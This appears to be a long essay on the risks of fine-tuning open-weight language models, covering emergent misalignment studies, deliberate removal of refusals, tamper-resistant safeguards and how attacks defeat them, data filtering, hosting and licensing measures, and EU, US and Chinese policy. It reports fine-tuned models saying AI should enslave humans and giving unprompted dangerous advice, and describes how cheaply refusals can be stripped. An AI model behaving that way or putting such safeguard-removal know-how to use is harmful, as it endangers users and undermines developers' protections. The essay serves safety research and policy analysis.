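Fine-tuning can make a model give harmful answers to harmless questions, as well as comply with harmful requests. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole the reply did not mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it wished for or what it thought of people. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its replies were misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice to users who had not asked for it. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned replies to the same questions.

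Two comparison models make the result convincing. One was trained on secure code for the same kind of requests, and the other on the insecure code, but with requests that explicitly asked for it for a computer-security class. Both behaved normally, so insecure code alone was not enough to cause the misbehavior. The original model seems to have learned something from its examples about what sort of assistant would deceive a user in this way. It also still refused many harmful requests, unlike a model trained to comply with them.

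The researchers had to use OpenAI's hosted service for GPT-4o, but the effect doesn't require a large model or adapter. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) replaced the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up extreme sports. Up to 40% of the resulting replies were misaligned, and 99% were coherent, up from 67% coherent in earlier open models trained on insecure code. The effect appeared in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. According to the summary of this work in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), it appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and one rank-1 adapter was enough to cause it. Such an adapter has 8,192 numbers for a 4096 × 4096 weight matrix.

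Larger models are susceptible too. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a test with Llama 3.3 70B, which fits on a 48 GB card. After training on risky financial advice, its rate of misaligned replies rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The result is much less reliable in open-weight models when the training data is insecure code. Betley and colleagues found a weaker effect in most of the open models they tried. *The Devil in the Details* (Dickson, 2025) repeated the experiment with nine Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models of 1B to 32B parameters. On average, 0.68% of the models' replies were misaligned, up from 0.07% before training. That is a tenfold rise, but so far below GPT-4o's 20% that the effect barely replicated. The subject of the training data seems to matter a lot. Bad advice in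 plain language resembles the test questions more than code does, and writing poor code may suggest only that a model is incompetent.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage also varies from question to question. They could partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers from the model's internal activations for each question before the narrow training. The training therefore seems to amplify tendencies the model already has. They also tried various learning-rate schedules to find a run that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed aligned elsewhere, but found no strong example.

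Soligo and colleagues (2026) suggest a reason. A model trained on bad financial advice can lower its loss by learning to give bad advice only about finance or by learning to give bad advice in general. The general version takes a smaller change to the weights, so ordinary training tends to produce it first. To get the narrow version, they had to add a penalty for changing the model's answers on other subjects. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fits this account. It identified a pattern of internal activity that grew stronger in misaligned models and that the company links to villainous characters in the original training text. Retraining on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behavior.

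A home user is most likely to cause this problem by training on a carelessly chosen dataset. Code written by another model may contain security holes, and advice scraped from a forum may be bad. Checks that improve a dataset, such as running the code or reading a sample of the answers, also reduce this risk. Asking the model a dozen open-ended questions on unrelated subjects, several times each, would reveal misalignment at the rates Turner and colleagues found, but would probably miss a rate of 0.68%, or about one reply in 150.

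### Willingness and ability

Anyone with the weights can also deliberately remove a model's refusals through further training, and this doesn't necessarily make the model less capable.

Fine-tuning changes whether a model refuses requests much more easily than it adds ability. A few thousand harmless examples are enough to weaken refusals by accident. But even the largest dataset in the QLoRA experiments barely raised the 65B LLaMA's exam score, and RadixArk needed weeks on 144 data-centre GPUs for its gain on hard command-line tasks. How much a bad actor gains from removing a model's refusals therefore depends on how much useful information the model could already provide on a dangerous subject.

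OpenAI tested both effects before it released its open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company acted as a skilled attacker and trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The imagined attacker had a strong technical team, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. At Runpod's November 2026 price, a million dollars rents one H100 for about 228,000 hours, or 26 years, so the test covers far more than a hobbyist could do.

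The biology results separate the model's willingness to answer from its ability fairly clearly. The released model scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. The altered version scored above the human experts. Much of the increase came from removing the refusals, since the model must already have had most of the knowledge. The altered model stayed below the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, a task where refusals were rarely a factor, even though OpenAI had made additional training data specifically for this skill.

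OpenAI then compared the altered model with o3, its own closed model from April 2025. The altered model scored one point higher on one biology test and worse on the rest. The comparison with open models mattered more to the decision to release, because a bad actor could already download those. On most tests, some other open model came close to the released gpt-oss. In tests with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, the altered model beat DeepSeek R1 by about 3 to 5 points. OpenAI had not given DeepSeek's model the same malicious training, so the real gap was probably smaller.

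OpenAI rates a model "High", its threshold for serious concern, if the model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and the company has a similar threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that even the altered model did not reach either threshold. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion because it wanted to release the model. But it used its best training methods, and it published the test with enough results for others to debate the conclusion.

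The result doesn't apply to the open models of late 2026. OpenAI used o3 as its point of comparison, and according to the autumn report, leading open models are only two to five months behind closed ones on several benchmarks. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, 凤凰网 reports scores of 69% for the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 74% for the leader. Software engineering and hacking are different skills but overlap a good deal, so removing refusals from such a model helps an attacker more than it did in 2025. Open models are much weaker in science. On Terminal-Bench-Science, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 63%, while most of the other open models scored below 10%. This suggests that biology is the less urgent concern for now, although a benchmark of scientific computing measures skill in biology only indirectly.

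The strongest open models don't fit on a single gaming card, but anyone can rent hardware that holds them. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB of memory, enough for the trillion-parameter Inkling at 4-bit precision, and would cost about $35 an hour at Runpod's price. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need three such servers. Hosted training services can be cheaper, but the company running them can see what its customers are doing. The limits of a gaming card therefore protect against casual misuse of the largest models but do little to stop a group with a few hundred dollars.

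A bad actor doesn't need to train anything. Wallace and colleagues point out that people have published "uncensored" versions of many open models, which anyone can download and use. A bad actor can also try to trick a closed model into answering, though its developer may notice and close the account. The developer doesn't supervise an altered model on a local disk, and nobody can recall it. Cheap fine-tuning mainly lets people remove a new model's refusals soon after its release, in whichever version suits them.

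### Private data, small languages and safety research

The same lack of supervision helps people with sensitive records. A clinic that wants a model to write up consultations in its own style could train one on a GPU on site, without any patient's notes leaving the building. A lawyer could do the same with case files, or a counselling service with its messages. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, the Open Source Initiative lists data privacy and control over the system among the reasons organisations choose open models. Hugging Face says governments can fine-tune such models on local data under their own laws.

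A model trained on local hardware can still memorise parts of its training data, so an adapter trained on patients' notes is itself a confidential file. A clinic could use it internally but should not publish it on Hugging Face.

Open weights help speakers of small languages, which companies have little reason to serve. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) opens with a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. With a closed service, it would have had to hand over the recordings and hope that the company took an interest. The Lao project described earlier had the same motive and a larger budget, and it shows how much an existing model can improve in a language it handled badly.

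The overall trend, however, is toward English. Laufer and colleagues found that descendants of multilingual models tend to list only English as a supported language. Of the models that list any language, three quarters include English, while Chinese comes second at 4.4%. The study relied on these labels, so some models may still work in languages they no longer list. But the figures suggest that most people fine-tune models for English-language work, and that cheap training alone will not improve support for other languages. It also takes good examples in each language, which for many languages are harder to get than the hardware.

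Safety research depends on access to weights more than most fields do. A researcher who wants to know why a model stopped refusing has to look at its activations or change its weights, and a closed service rarely allows either. 凤凰网 reports that in the latest round of the three main machine-learning conferences, three times as many papers used only open-weight models as used only closed ones. Much of the work on emergent misalignment could be done on a gaming card, and the half-billion-parameter models that Turner and colleagues used would run on an old laptop's graphics card. Dickson tested nine models in a single-author paper.

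Results from small models can be misleading, though. A team that had tried the insecure-code experiment only on small open models might have seen a rate below 1% and stopped investigating. The effect became obvious with GPT-4o, a closed model, and many other groups then used open models to study its causes.

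## What developers, hosting sites and lawmakers can do about altered models

A developer has the most influence over a model before its release. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests and block users. But *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) points out that these controls do not apply once the weights are public. From then on, the only technical protection is whatever the developer has built into the weights.

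### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Because fine-tuning removes refusals more easily than it adds knowledge, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9B models from scratch, some on a full collection of text and others on a version without documents related to biological threats. Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Over 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to raise concern and stayed in.
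2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain the unwanted material. The program removed those above a threshold.

The first stage, a blocklist, handled most of the text with little computation, so the classifier added less than 1% to the computation for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, about 8% of the total.

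O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on topics such as virology. The questions are harmless, but correct answers indicate more dangerous knowledge. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version that hid the list of options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

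O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on up to 305 million tokens about the missing subject, over 10,000 steps, and the models still resisted relearning it. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, so a home user is unlikely to undo this protection by accident. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a finished model's internal activity on harmful topics, quickly lost its effect in the same test.

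A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone puts in the prompt, and no combination of defences in the study withstood every attack. The study's models were also small, and weaker than other open models of their size. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. It would therefore probably not prevent emergent misalignment. It also seems poorly suited to keeping models from learning to hack, since much of that skill is ordinary programming, which developers want models to have.

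Removing whole documents also loses useful text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. One method leaves medical tokens out of the loss, much like the masked prompt in fine-tuning, and a second also replaces them with a placeholder. With the second method, a 1.8B model learned so little medicine that an unfiltered model could have matched it with a 7,000th of the computation, compared with about a 30th for document filtering. The filtered models also learned to refuse medical questions better than an unfiltered one, which weakens the objection that a model must know a subject to recognise what to refuse.

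Any filter on training data will miss some unwanted documents. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov and colleagues train a model so that unwanted knowledge collects in a chosen set of parameters, which the developer can remove before release. The method still works well when some documents are mislabelled, but it makes training less efficient.

### Training a model to resist later changes

All these methods require training a model from scratch, so many researchers have looked for a safeguard that developers can add to a finished one. Two methods from 2024, RepNoise and TAR, became the standard examples. RepNoise trains a model to turn its internal representations of harmful requests into random noise. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, which first suppresses the dangerous knowledge in a similar way, then simulates an attacker's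 fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the safeguard survives. The team tested TAR against 28 attacks and claimed that it withstood up to 5,000 training steps.

Qi and colleagues showed how fragile such claims can be. The original RepNoise test gave the attacker's examples in the same order every time. When Qi and colleagues repeated the tests, shuffling the examples could by itself make both defences fail. Small differences in the training software, settings or prompt format also changed the results. They compare the problem to rating safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe withstands an expert with common tools for 15 minutes, and a claim about a model should state its limits just as precisely.

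The number of training steps is a poor limit to rely on because the attacker chooses it. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) cites a similar point from earlier security research, that few realistic attackers can make 100 attempts but not 1,000.

Broader tests confirmed the criticism. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B with added defences. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test. Attacks could push every model above 0.74 on a scale from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a fully useful harmful answer).

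In *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, Proud and Fram (2026) tried to delete particular facts and skills from finished models, again using harmless stand-ins such as geography and the programming language Perl. No method they tested could remove the target, spare related skills and withstand further training all at once. Their most selective edits to Perl skills lost at least half of their effect after fine-tuning on eight examples. They work for Reflection, which releases open-weight models and would benefit from a method that worked, so their negative result is fairly convincing.

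They also found that rounding the weights to 16 bits for release can erase small changes, just as it can when a user merges an adapter. In some runs, the effect of the deletion was 2.3 to 7.2 times smaller in the saved file than during training. Developers could easily miss this problem, so they should test the exact file they plan to publish.

### Suppressing knowledge during the original training

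One of the more promising results of 2026 combines filtering with active suppression. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also used medicine as a stand-in. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then used part of it as negative examples. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the direction that raised the loss on medical documents. They then counted how many tokens of medical text each model needed in fine-tuning to match an unfiltered model's loss on such text:

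| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224M | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521M | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03B | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

General performance hardly suffered, although the models also got somewhat worse at biology.

The total compute is still tiny. At six operations per parameter per token, training a 1.03B-parameter model on 2.09 million tokens requires about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations, which takes about three minutes on an RTX 4090 running at 40% of its theoretical speed.

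Filtering alone failed after 0.10 million tokens here, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 305 million, but the two studies used different measures. This one measured loss on medical articles, which a model can lower partly by picking up their style and vocabulary. That is much easier than learning the answers to specialised questions, which O'Brien and colleagues tested. Neither study used truly dangerous material, so it is unclear which measure is closer to the real risk.

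### How much time a safeguard buys

The essay *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200. This is plausible, since the attacks took 17 hours on two H200 cards, and 34 GPU-hours at $5 an hour cost $170. But the filtered models withstood that much training, so breaking the safeguard should cost more than $200, the price the essay gives for it. *Deep Ignorance* also argues that good training data would be harder to get than computing time. The collection of biology, chemistry and security material it drew on cost over $200,000 to make, including the collection's test questions.

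Computing costs keep falling, however. The essay uses estimates that better hardware makes a given result 1.4 times cheaper each year, or 4.2 times with better training methods included. To keep the cost of undoing a safeguard above $10,000 for three years, it would have to cost this much today:

hardware only: $10,000 × 1.4³ ≈ $27,000

hardware and methods: $10,000 × 4.2³ ≈ $741,000

The essay concludes that safeguards can at best buy time for other protections, such as measures against the weapons themselves. A lot depends on how the cost grows with the size of the model, which the essay writes as

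cost ∝ (number of parameters)ᵏ

If *k* is above 1, large models become disproportionately hard to alter. The essay found no published measurements, but Glarou and Jaggi's figures allow a rough estimate. The computation equals tokens times parameters, apart from a constant, so from the smallest model to the largest it grew by:

filtering alone: (0.10 / 0.13) × (1,030 / 113) ≈ 7, so k ≈ 0.9

with suppression: (2.09 / 0.39) × (1,030 / 113) ≈ 49, so k ≈ 1.8

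That trend is encouraging for suppression, but it comes from four small models, and the largest used a different suppression strength. Even if the trend continued to 70B models, the computation would take only about four days on a 4090.

### Staged release and licences

A developer can release a model in stages, first as a hosted service, then to selected researchers and finally to everyone. This gives outsiders time to find problems while the developer can still withdraw the model. OpenAI did something similar internally with its worst-case test of gpt-oss. But once the developer shares the weights with researchers, this works only if nobody passes them on. Meta approved researchers one by one for the first LLaMA, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly.

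Developers can also withhold related material. O'Brien and colleagues published their models and code but withheld the documents their filter had removed, which would make it easier to restore the missing knowledge.

A licence can forbid harmful uses or the removal of safeguards, but someone has to enforce it. It has some force against a company that sells a product built on the model, because the developer can identify and sue the company, but it does little against an anonymous person with a copy on a home computer. Apache 2, the licence for Qwen3.8-27B, does not restrict how people use the model. A stricter licence would still give the developer grounds to ask a hosting site to remove an altered copy.

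### What hosting sites can do

A hosting site can choose which files to distribute, but it cannot control what happens on its users' computers. In 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model fine-tuned on posts from the message board 4chan. People who already had the file could keep it. A site can also require users to request access, as Hugging Face does for the biology documents behind the *Deep Ignorance* blocklist.

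Removal works best when it is quick and aimed at popular files. In Kliukovkin's sample of adapters, the most popular 1% accounted for almost a third of the month's downloads, and these were fewer than a hundred files, few enough to review by hand.

Automatic tests could cover the rest. Hugging Face receives up to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day. If loading each one and sending it a fixed set of harmful requests took five minutes on an H100, the site would need up to 17.5 GPU-hours a day, or about $77 at Runpod's price. It could show the refusal rate on the model's page. Labeling models this way seems better than removing them automatically, because researchers and novelists also have reasons to want a model that refuses less.

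### Keeping refusals during ordinary fine-tuning

Users who fine-tune a model for harmless purposes can preserve its refusals fairly easily, because they aren't trying to defeat the protection. The simplest method is to add examples of harmful requests paired with suitable refusals to the training data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), Bianchi and colleagues found that including a few hundred such examples, 3% of the training set, substantially improved the safety of LLaMA models. Adding too many made the models refuse harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

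In a dataset of 3,000 examples, 3% is only 90, so it may be worth trying 200 or 300. The original model can write the refusals. The user should then repeat the before-and-after refusal tests from the previous section.

Another option is to keep the probabilities of the first few answer tokens close to their original values, which preserved more refusals in the experiments described earlier. This requires changing the loss function, which would be easiest in plain TRL. Hosted training services can apply such methods for all their customers, but Hossain and colleagues note that the developer of an open-weight model cannot impose them on people who train it elsewhere.

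### When European law treats a modifier as a provider

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when someone who alters another company's model also becomes a provider. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, this happens only if the alteration uses more than a third as much computation as training the original model did.

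A home project comes nowhere near this. LoRA needs about four operations per parameter for each token. For a 27B model and 3,000 examples of about 2,000 tokens:

4 × 27 billion × 6 million tokens ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁷ operations

Gradient checkpointing would raise this to about 10¹⁸ operations. The Commission generally counts a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. A third of that is 3.3 × 10²², about 50,000 times as many as the home fine-tuning run used. A 4090 would need about 16 years to perform that many operations.

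The real limit for a model of this size is usually far higher. If the developer trained the 27B model on 30 trillion tokens, at six operations per parameter per token, the original training took 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations. A third of that is 1.6 × 10²⁴, or 2.5 million times the computation of the home fine-tuning run. However, many developers don't publish these figures. The guidelines set fixed thresholds for modifiers who cannot know or estimate the original computation, according to *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. For an ordinary general-purpose model, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations.

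The difference could affect a company such as RadixArk, whose run of 62,000 GPU-hours would amount to about 9 × 10²² operations if each card averaged 400 trillion per second. That exceeds the fixed threshold but is far below a third of the operations assumed for the original training.

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the changes and the new training data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemptions do not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. A model with a research-only licence, like the first LLaMA, would not qualify either, because the licence must allow free use, modification and distribution.

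The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. So far it seems to have focused on large developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in November about safety incidents.

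The one-third rule comes from guidelines that are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The EU also amended the Act in 2026, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, a research project's commentary, the amendment delays some duties and simplifies others for smaller organisations. It also extends restrictions on intimate deepfakes made without consent and on AI-generated child abuse material. Someone who alters a model slightly can therefore avoid a provider's duties and still break the law through what the model produces.

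### American and Chinese policy

The United States and China have both encouraged open-weight models. The US government's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for a supportive environment for them and let developers decide whether to release their models. According to Qi and colleagues, the US standards agency NIST had suggested tamper-resistant safeguards a year earlier as one way to manage the risks. But such safeguards have not proved dependable enough to base a rule on.

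China promoted international open-source cooperation in its Global AI Governance Action Plan, also from July 2025. China's main rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in China. They don't apply to training an adapter for private use, but someone who offers the altered model as a public chatbot can have legal duties under them. Neither approach gives a government much control over weights that people have already downloaded.

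### Should developers release the weights at all?

Opponents of releasing powerful models argue mainly that it can't be undone. The International AI Safety Report, which O'Brien and colleagues quote, states that once weights are public, nobody can withdraw all the copies. If someone finds a dangerous ability in a hosted model a year after launch, the company can quickly block it. With an open model, the ability stays available, and better tools may make it easier to use over time.

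Supporters of open release reply that developers should judge a release by the risk it adds. If people can already download a similar model, one more release changes little, and withholding it mainly hurts honest users. OpenAI used this comparison when it released gpt-oss. But each release raises the baseline for the next, so every step can look small even if the models become far more dangerous over several years. A developer therefore also needs a fixed limit, such as OpenAI's "High" threshold.

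The best arguments for open weights are that they spread control of the technology and allow independent scrutiny. Very few organisations can afford to train a large model. If they all keep their weights private, they decide who may use the technology, for what purpose and at what price, and outsiders have to rely on the companies' accounts of its faults. With open weights, a clinic, a broadcaster or a small country can run a model that no company can switch off. Researchers can also test safety claims independently, as Qi and colleagues did with RepNoise and TAR.

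Opponents answer that companies could give trusted researchers access without publishing the weights. This is only partly convincing, because a company can refuse access to its critics or end it when the results are embarrassing. Opponents also doubt that downloads spread much power, since users still depend on a few developers for new models. This objection is stronger, but a published model remains useful even if its developer never releases another.

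The strength of each side's case depends on the model. For a 27B model with no dangerous knowledge beyond what people can already download, the benefits of release are clear and the additional risk is small. For a model that could give a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, the inability to recall it after release should count for more, because the available safeguards are too easy to undo. Filtering could move some models from the second group to the first if it works as well at full scale as it did at 6.9 billion parameters. Hacking is a harder case because the skills that make a model dangerous also help people find and fix security flaws.
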